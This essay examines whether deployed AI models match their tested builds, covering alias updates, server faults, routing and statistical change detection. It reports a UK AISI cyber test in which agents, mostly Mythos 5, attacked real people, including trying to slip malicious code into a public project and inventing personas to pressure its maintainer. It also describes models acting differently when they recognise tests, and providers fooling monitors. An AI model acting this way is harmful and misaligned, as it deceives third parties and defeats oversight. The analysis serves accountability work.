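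Even a real improvement in test results may not carry over to ordinary use. A later build may scheme less in tests because training worked, or because it has become better at recognising tests. Claude Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but UK AISI found it better at telling tests from real use when asked. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful system prompts, increased modestly. Mowshowitz quotes another explanation from Anthropic, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse.

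### Tests with safeguards switched off

Testers sometimes have the released model's weights but deliberately run them in a different system from the one served to users. They commonly run cyber tests without classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that the institute switches classifiers off and allows access to the open internet to find out the most a capable attacker could do with a model. If a filter stopped the attack, the tester would not learn whether the model could have completed it, and a later jailbreak might get past that filter.

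In July 2026, this policy had consequences outside the test. UK AISI did 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one from the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

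According to the Turkish news channel TRT Haber, Anthropic replied that the test conditions did not reflect its standard production models and that the usual safeguards were off, while OpenAI replied that the conditions did not represent everyday use. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI in similar words about a separate incident, in a test by the security firm Irregular. UK AISI had already said in its own report that the test did not resemble normal use. Anthropic also runs its cyber tests this way and calls the practice standard.

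Everyone therefore agrees about the conditions, and the reply is correct about frequency. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but customers should not expect an agent to attack strangers in a fifth of its tasks, because the challenge was very hard, some prompts contained an error that made it look impossible by the intended route, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The filters might also have blocked some of the steps. Anthropic says in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

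The reply is less convincing as an account of the model itself, because switching off a filter leaves the weights unchanged. In its review of three earlier incidents, Anthropic distinguishes models without filters from helpful-only builds, and notes that the models involved still had their safety training. UK AISI likewise describes switching off only the filters, so the build that deceived the maintainer was safety-trained. Anthropic accepts much of this. The Indian Express, reporting on Anthropic's analysis of the incident, quotes the company as saying that the failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents and pointed to wider problems with how the model behaved in evaluations.

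Later experiments also suggest that missing safeguards were only part of the cause, because other models behaved differently under similar conditions. When Anthropic restarted the agent from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0–13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

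The low rates may not show how those other models behave outside tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

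Normal use also differs between customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the missing filters as the ones Anthropic deploys with general-release models such as Fable 5. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. If any of them use it without those filters, UK AISI's test was closer to their normal use than to an ordinary Fable 5 customer's.

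Publishing results with and without safeguards would settle part of this dispute. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, proposed this when o1 was still a leading model. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by bypassing them or stealing the weights. Results with safeguards, including under deliberate attack, show how hard they are to bypass. FAR.AI illustrated the proposal by measuring four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how often they complied with dangerous requests.

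| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Only GPT-4o combined high knowledge with frequent compliance. On knowledge alone, o1 would seem as dangerous as GPT-4o, and compliance rates alone would not show that o1 scored much higher on knowledge than Gemini. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with questions harmless enough to pass the filters. Its illustrative limits, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary.

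The same approach would help with UK AISI's incident. If agents attempted something harmful in 21% of runs on a hard task and the filters stopped 95% of those attempts, harmful attempts would get through in about 1% of runs. If the filters stopped only half, that would rise to about 10%. The 21% comes from the institute's result, but the companies relied on the filters' success rate in their reply without giving it.

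Developers may worry that publishing detailed scores for models without safeguards would tell attackers which ones are worth jailbreaking. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* allows a less revealing minimum, in which the company discloses only whether the model passed a threshold set in advance and lets government institutes test the version without safeguards. Current model cards give partial results. xAI publishes Grok 4.20's scores on dangerous knowledge before safeguards and its refusal rates after safety training, but says only that its separate filter for chemical and biological requests refuses "almost all" direct ones.

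Results with and without safeguards also need separate labels. A result without safeguards applies to a particular build, while one with safeguards applies to the whole served system and needs repeating whenever the developer changes them. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5.

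## Does a model name keep meaning the same system after release?

Even if a developer tests the exact build it releases, it may replace that build a few months later or change the filters and servers around it within days. Whether the model's name still refers to the tested system depends partly on the kind of name. Aliases are designed to move to new builds, and providers often say so. Dated identifiers probably keep referring to the same weights, although outsiders cannot confirm this. The rest of the served system can change under either kind of name.

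### From model name to answer

Suppose a researcher asks a hosted model a question about network security. The request goes through roughly the stages below, though the order varies between services. The provider can change something at every stage without changing the model name.

| Stage | What happens | What the provider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The service looks up which build the name stands for | The build behind an alias |
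| Routing | The service picks a group of servers, and sometimes another model | Rules based on region, account, length or subject |
| Input filter | A classifier checks the request | The classifier, its threshold, and what happens to flagged requests |
| System prompt | The service adds its own instructions, and sometimes retrieved documents | The wording and the documents |
| Weights | The build processes the text | Further training, and the precision of the stored weights |
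| Hardware and inference software | Chips calculate probabilities and software draws the tokens | Type of chip, batch size, sampling code |
| Output filter | A classifier checks the answer | The same as for the input filter |

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision. A quantised copy is strictly a different build, because its weights differ slightly from the originals, but hosts usually sell it under the original name.

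Several companies say that they change which model an alias refers to. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's documentation, in which an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's, in which aliases "update over time". Groq, which hosts other developers' open-weight models, automatically sends requests for old Llama names to newer variants. Cohere warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model" may stop a seed from reproducing earlier answers. The code example beside that warning uses a dated name, command-a-plus-05-2026, but Cohere does not say there whether dated names are exempt.

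### Aliases that moved to new builds

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept an unusually full public record of changes to its alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades in nineteen months, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, at intervals of seven days to five months. Some of the changes were large. The March 2025 upgrade to V3-0324 raised the alias's scores from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME, the mathematics competition, and from 39.2% to 49.2% on a programming test. Someone who tested deepseek-chat the week before that upgrade and repeated the test the week after would have sent identical requests to two quite different models.

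Each of the log's ten entries marks a point when a safety result for deepseek-chat could have gone out of date. None includes a refusal rate or any other safety score, so the log doesn't show whether any result did.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at another model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the name for shutdown in July. The new name, deepseek-v4-flash, looks more specific because it contains a version number, but it stood for three builds in less than five months. On 31 July DeepSeek put a newly post-trained build behind it, and on 10 September it retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. DeepSeek's app did not receive the July build at the same time as the API, so the two services also differed for a while.

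These upgrades were not silent updates, because DeepSeek published the date and the new build each time. A researcher who noted when a test ran can look up which build answered, except perhaps on the day of a switch. (The log does contain slips. Its entry for January 2025 introduces deepseek-reasoner as DeepSeek-R1, then tells users that the same name calls DeepSeek-V3.)

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was much harder to follow from outside. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous build, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant the old build, the new build, the new build with a different system prompt,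 and the old build again. Two users could reach different builds at the same moment during the rollout, during the rollback, and before the launch, when OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users.

OpenAI did not announce the April update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a reader of GPT-4o's card would not have learned about the builds that followed. OpenAI did run safety tests on the April update, but they focused mainly on malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

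The incident concerned ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not mention the dated model versions it sells through its API. A researcher using gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that week may have noticed no change.

OpenAI warns that its comparison values for older models may differ from those published at launch, which suggests that models still change after release. The warning also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI runs that card's tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, so changed filters cannot explain a different value on them. That leaves changes to the model, changes to the test, and chance. A reader who finds two different figures for GPT-5.3 Instant in two cards cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

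### When the version is in dispute

For a regulator, not knowing which version of a model did something can matter more than a shift in its evaluation score. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. They write that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

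They conclude that this "effectively" broke the audit trail. That seems right for outsiders, who would need both versions to check whether the fix worked and cannot tell whether xAI retrained the model or only added a filter. But regulators can ask xAI for internal records and may know more than the public.

Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a change for the worse. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared GPT-4's behaviour in March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of the model's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that part of this drop came from a change in output format. By June the model was adding formatting marks around its code, which prevent even correct code from running.

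The objection matters for anyone who concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. It matters less for a company whose software ran the model's output automatically, because that software would have broken either way. A safety grader could similarly misclassify refusals if a new build wrapped them in a format the grader did not recognise.

Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, which they take as a hint that the infrastructure had silently changed. But they used the web interface, where they could not control the randomness, and ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary sampling variation explains the result at least as well.

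### Fingerprints behind six OpenAI names

Dated identifiers are supposed to solve the problem that aliases create. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether they do by collecting OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code returned with each response that identifies the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 69,600 requests, 11,600 to each of six model names, in rounds of 100, or about two rounds per name per day. They kept the prompt, seed, temperature of 0, account and internet address the same, so any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

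| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated | 77 | 14.8% |

The dated names had fewer fingerprints than the aliases in most cases, but none came close to having just one. The paper therefore concludes that fingerprints cannot serve as a stable reference for an evaluation, even under dated names. That conclusion is sound, but the study does not show that the models behind the dated names kept changing their behaviour, because it counted fingerprints and did not compare answers.

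OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. A change in infrastructure or configuration could therefore produce a new fingerprint while the weights stay the same. OpenAI says only that users "may" see different outputs when the fingerprint changes.

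In 2023 OpenAI expected to update the relevant settings "a few times a year", far less often than 37 to 223 fingerprints in two months would suggest. OpenAI may now change its servers much more often. Or it may run one build on many groups of servers at once, each with its own label, so a user could see dozens of fingerprints in an afternoon even if nothing had changed. The paper reports that the labels both rotate and drift, but its totals cover the whole two months and don't show how much of the variety came from each.

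Responses with the same fingerprint can still differ. In an example on the 2023 page, OpenAI asked a model five times for a news excerpt about a journey to Mars, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts, from 72 to 113 tokens long. OpenAI writes that the fingerprint changes whenever the user changes the request settings, but in this example it didn't change when OpenAI lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 and added the seed.

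Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. They later treat the variety of fingerprints as noise that a method for recognising models would have to tolerate.

The overlaps between names are more informative. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that build. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with its dated counterpart. The other two dated GPT-4o names shared no fingerprints with each other or with any other name. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend on the build, among other things. If so, a shared fingerprint is fair evidence that two requests reached the same build, but a new one is very weak evidence of a different build.

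Researchers may soon lose this evidence. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

### Three faults under unchanged names

Faults in the servers behind a model name can affect its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September 2025, all in the infrastructure outside the model's weights.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's service started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. Initially this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the service spread its load increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. After one message was misrouted,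 later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

A misconfiguration on 25 August caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third involved the code that picks the most probable tokens. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. In late August it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which also changed the served system slightly,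 because a few borderline tokens may now be included or excluded differently.

Sonnet 4's API name still included a date at the time, but this did not protect users because the faults were in the servers. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. Anthropic blames noisy tests and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A safety test could easily have missed the problem too. Suppose a model normally fails on 5% of harmful requests, but on 15% of those sent to the wrong server. With 16% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would be 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 15% = 6.6%. That 1.6-point rise is well within the three points that chance can produce between two tests of 400 prompts. Anthropic did not report whether the faults affected refusals.

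Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though users commonly suspected at the time that it did. It posted notices during the investigation in a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), and announced there on 12 September that it had found the causes. The full account followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Until then, a researcher who had tested Sonnet 4 in late August could not have known that some answers might have come from a faulty set-up.

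### Requests that another model answers

Sometimes a provider deliberately sends a request to a different model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to the models' joint system card (Anthropic, 2026), what happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reached the model.

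In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can also choose automatic fallback, and the response then records that another model answered. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is always on.

The same test can therefore produce different results under one name. In a hypothetical test of 400 harmful cyber requests, the classifiers catch 300. Opus 4.8 gives harmful help with 12 of those, and Fable 5 does so with 5 of the remaining 100. A tester using the app would count 17 failures (4.25%), while one using the API with its default settings would count only 5 (1.25%), because the blocked requests look like refusals there. Both counts are correct, but only the second measures Fable 5 and its classifiers alone.

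Anthropic notes that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Mythos 5's results show that the underlying weights score far higher. Since flagged requests fall back to the most recent Opus model, a new Opus release would also change some of Fable 5's answers, even if Fable 5 itself did not change.

The classifiers can also change. On 11 June 2026 Anthropic recorded in the card's changelog that the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier models now triggers a fallback to Opus. The name Fable 5 stayed the same. Unlike the faults of 2025, this kind of routing is visible to anyone who reads the card and saves the complete response rather than only the text of the answer.

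### The same model at different hosts

Developers often sell a model through cloud companies as well as directly, and anyone may host an open-weight model. Each host uses the same or nearly the same name for the model but chooses its own filters, numerical precision and retirement dates.

Content filters are the difference most likely to change a safety result. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Azure might therefore block a harmful request that GPT-5 would answer through OpenAI's API.

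Numerical precision is harder to check because, of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. Replicate goes further than the other hosts in identifying deployments. It names each one by a hash of its contents and keeps old ones available, so a researcher can return to the same one later.

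Faults also vary between hosts. In August 2025, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these outside platforms. Someone comparing the hosts that month might have concluded that they ran different builds.

A model's retirement date determines how long its evaluations can be reproduced. Baseten's *Model API deprecation (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* and CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V3.2 Model* give different retirement dates for DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek replaced the model on its own service on a third date.

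| Model | Developer's own service | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Retired 20 April 2026 | Amazon Bedrock: listed until 10 September 2026 |
| Cohere's command-r-03-2024 | Retired 15 September 2025 | Amazon Bedrock: 19 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Replaced behind deepseek-chat on 24 April 2026 | Baseten: 6 March 2026; CloudBase: 16 July 2026 |

In June 2026, a researcher could no longer repeat a test of DeepSeek V3.2 through deepseek-chat, but could still do so through CloudBase. Baseten also offers to run the retired weights privately on request. The researcher would still have to show that the new host's filters or precision had not caused any difference in the result.

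A host may also add its own dates to model names. CloudBase recommends deepseek-v4-flash-202605 as a replacement, but DeepSeek's log has no V4-Flash release in May 2026, only one in April and one in July. The label "Direct from Original Vendor" beside the name may mean CloudBase passes requests to DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek could have changed the build in July while the name kept its May date.

### Why providers keep the name

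Providers have good reasons not to rename a model after every change. API customers write the model's name into their software, which keeps using that name until somebody edits it. If a provider could fix a dangerous fault only by issuing a new name, customers who never updated their code would keep using the faulty version. OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt reached ChatGPT users within hours because they did not have to do anything. Similarly, the safeguards OpenAI strengthened after UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would protect few people if attackers could keep using the old name.

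Compatibility is another reason a name can come to refer to a different model. When DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in September 2024, it kept both names working so that existing programs would not break. Old builds also occupy hardware that a host could use for newer ones, and Baseten gives a similar reason for retiring models once stronger alternatives are available.

It would be impractical to rename a model whenever the hardware or software that runs it changes. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three. A separate name for every chip, software patch and routing rule would mean hundreds of names, most of them for differences no user would notice.

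These are reasons to keep a model's name when the system behind it changes, but not to leave the change unrecorded. Providers already offer a reasonable compromise on builds, with an alias for customers who want automatic improvements and a dated identifier for those who need consistency. Users have no such choice for filters, system prompts and routing, where a dated log would be the nearest substitute. The log need not delay an urgent repair, because a provider can publish the entry afterwards, just as OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update a week after the rollout.

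## Can outsiders detect a changed build from its answers?

Apart from backend fingerprints, which OpenAI is phasing out, an outsider's main evidence of an unannounced change is the model's answers. In an ideal case, the model would always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a single different answer would prove a change. Suppose an update altered the answers to 5% of all prompts, and an outsider had saved the answers to n random prompts and sent them again after the update. The chance of finding no difference would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 prompts would be enough to detect the update with 95% probability. If the update altered only 1% of answers, the outsider would need 299 prompts.

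Outsiders can't detect a changed build from its answers because hosted models vary too much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same open-weight models, always taking the most probable token. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly. An outsider who treated every difference as a changed build would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

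An outsider has to compare how often different answers occur, which can take a lot of data. If an update raises the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt from 10% to 15%, the outsider needs nearly 700 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reduces the data needed by comparing whole answers instead of one feature of them. The tester first collects reference samples, which are answers from a known system, such as a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The tester collected an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the service, or 250 from each.

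The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. If A is the average count for pairs within the reference set, B the average within the service's set, and C the average for pairs with one answer from each, the distance is, up to a scaling factor,

D = A + B − 2C

If both sets come from the same model, answers should agree as often across the sets as within them, so D should be close to zero. If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 11 across them, D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2.

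A permutation test shows whether chance could produce a distance that large. The tester mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two sets of 250, and calculates D again. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the original. If only 8 did, p = 0.008, and the tester concludes that the two systems differ.

Gao and colleagues tried their test on models that they had quantised or watermarked (adjusted so that the output carries a hidden statistical signal). Its median power, or how often it detects a real difference, was 77.4% with a 5% false-alarm rate, but power varied greatly between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantisation of Llama-3 70B, but detected it only 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma-2 9B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

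It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for safety work because it suggests a late round of training on one subject affects answers on others, so a tester need not guess what the developer changed.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one host) for four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The team did not share its results with any host before publication.

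A failed test shows that the answers differ, but the cause may not be the weights. The team had to adjust its set-up for Llama 3.1 because the standard prompt format inserts the current date, which the hosts apparently left out. Cai and colleagues warn that differences in inference software alone can produce large distances between the outputs of unaltered copies of one model. A pass is also weak evidence that the build is unchanged, because the test often misses 8-bit quantisation.

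### Log-probabilities and near-ties

A service that returns token probabilities reveals much more per request than one that returns only text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests. To compare two dates, it averages the differences between these per-token averages over all tokens and uses a permutation test to check whether the result is statistically significant.

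The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Ordinary training shifts nearly all the weights a little, which changes the output probabilities for almost any prompt. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with every method the team tried.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned them and Anthropic did not. For endpoints that don't, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT, a method that needs only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding differences make the model sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights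 usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and sends each one three times in every later check. If an input's two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five inputs in the same check is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

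The table compares the methods on small models that the researchers altered on purpose. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The two studies used different models and alterations, so scores are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Method | Needs | AUC | Cost per year |
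|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2026 | B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | Text | 0.88 | $67 |

Both methods also found changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: the host had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different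 model with 14 billion parameters.

Tracking found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the researchers followed from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis saw 129 backend fingerprints behind that same name in two months of 2026. The two studies' periods don't overlap, and the alarm threshold was high enough that small shifts would not have triggered it. Even so, together these results are the best outside evidence that a dated name can keep the same weights while the fingerprints vary.

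B3IT does not work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 low-priced endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. The method failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. An outsider would have the same problem with any frontier model whose reasoning is hidden.

Neither method shows why the answers changed, so new hardware may look the same as new training. The changes they miss matter more for a safety claim. A harmless one-token prompt such as "x" would probably never trigger a filter for dangerous requests, so a provider could switch off its biology classifier or start sending cyber questions to another model without changing the probabilities after "x". These detectors mainly monitor the build and the software that runs it, while refusal rates also depend on the safeguards around the build.

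### Recognising a model family

Outsiders can use fingerprinting to identify which known model is behind an endpoint, a coarser task than detecting a changed build. The best-known tool, LLMmap, sends eight crafted queries and can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. Chauvin and colleagues point out that its designers chose queries whose answers differ greatly between models but barely change when a model is slightly modified. LLMmap could therefore expose a host that sells one company's model under another's name. It is the wrong tool for detecting whether GPT-4o received another round of training last week, because it is meant to give the same result before and after.

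Asking the model to identify itself works even less well. Models' answers tend to give the right family and developer but not the right size or precision. Cai and colleagues could often make other models deny their identity by adding a system prompt that identified them as Meta's LLaMA.

### Where tests of the output fail

Cai and colleagues examined what happens when a provider has a reason to hide a substitution, such as saving money with a cheaper model. Quantising a model is enough to defeat some tests. The team trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each of several models and their quantised copies. The classifiers were about 50% accurate at identifying which version had produced an answer, no better than chance. Benchmarks hardly helped either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

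Mixed routing, where the provider sends only some requests to the substitute, is harder still to detect because most answers come from the advertised model. When 20% of answers came from a quantised copy, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Power falls this far because D behaves like a squared distance. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, D shrinks to q² of its full value. With q = 0.2, D is only 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to compensate. Mixed routing can also happen by accident. Anthropic's misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16%, which would have reduced D to less than 3% of its full value.

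A provider that recognises the test prompts can avoid detection by answering them with the genuine model, log-probabilities included, and everything else with a cheaper one. Known benchmark questions and "What model are you?" are easy to recognise, and a test that sends the letter "x" every hour from the same account presumably is too. Cai and colleagues describe this as a possible attack but did not catch a provider doing it. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider caught giving special answers to monitors would suffer more than one that had merely updated a model without saying so. The scenario is probably more relevant to little-known resellers than to large developers, but a regulator who relies on such tests can't assume that providers are acting in good faith.

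Testers can make their prompts harder to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting them into a public set that anyone can rerun and a secret set that changes over time. If only the secret set shows a change in the build, the provider may have adapted to the public one. Testers would also have to vary accounts, locations and timing so that their requests look like ordinary traffic.

*DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test by Zhu and colleagues, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service, so the tester doesn't have to send repeated prompts that could reveal the test. The tester generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks will be spread about evenly across many prompts. The method can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra because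 it needs a local copy.

### The missing reference sample

All the statistical tests above compare an endpoint with a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights. For a closed model, outsiders have only earlier answers from the same endpoint, all from after the release.

Suppose a developer runs its safety tests in March on a near-final checkpoint and releases a slightly different build in April. An outsider tracks log-probabilities from release day to September and sees no change. The outsider can fairly conclude that the build has probably stayed the same since April, but further queries can't reveal that the March results describe a different build. The same limit would have applied to o1's preparedness evaluations.

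Outside testers with early access are better placed to detect a change. A group such as UK AISI or SecureBio could save a few hundred answers to neutral prompts while it has the checkpoint, then send the same prompts to the public system on release day. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that an auditor who certifies a model before release wants to know whether the public gets the same one. The comparison would be fair only if both systems had the same system prompt and settings, and these often differ before a launch. A clear difference would still give the group reason to ask the developer what had changed.

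Developers could also publish such a sample with the system card, so anyone could make the comparison. A match would not prove the builds are identical, because these tests miss many small changes, and outsiders would need the developer's help to get that proof.

### Re-testing the public system

Outsiders can also test whatever build the public gets without determining whether it is the one originally evaluated. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. iAfrica gives some of the results, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch.

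| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
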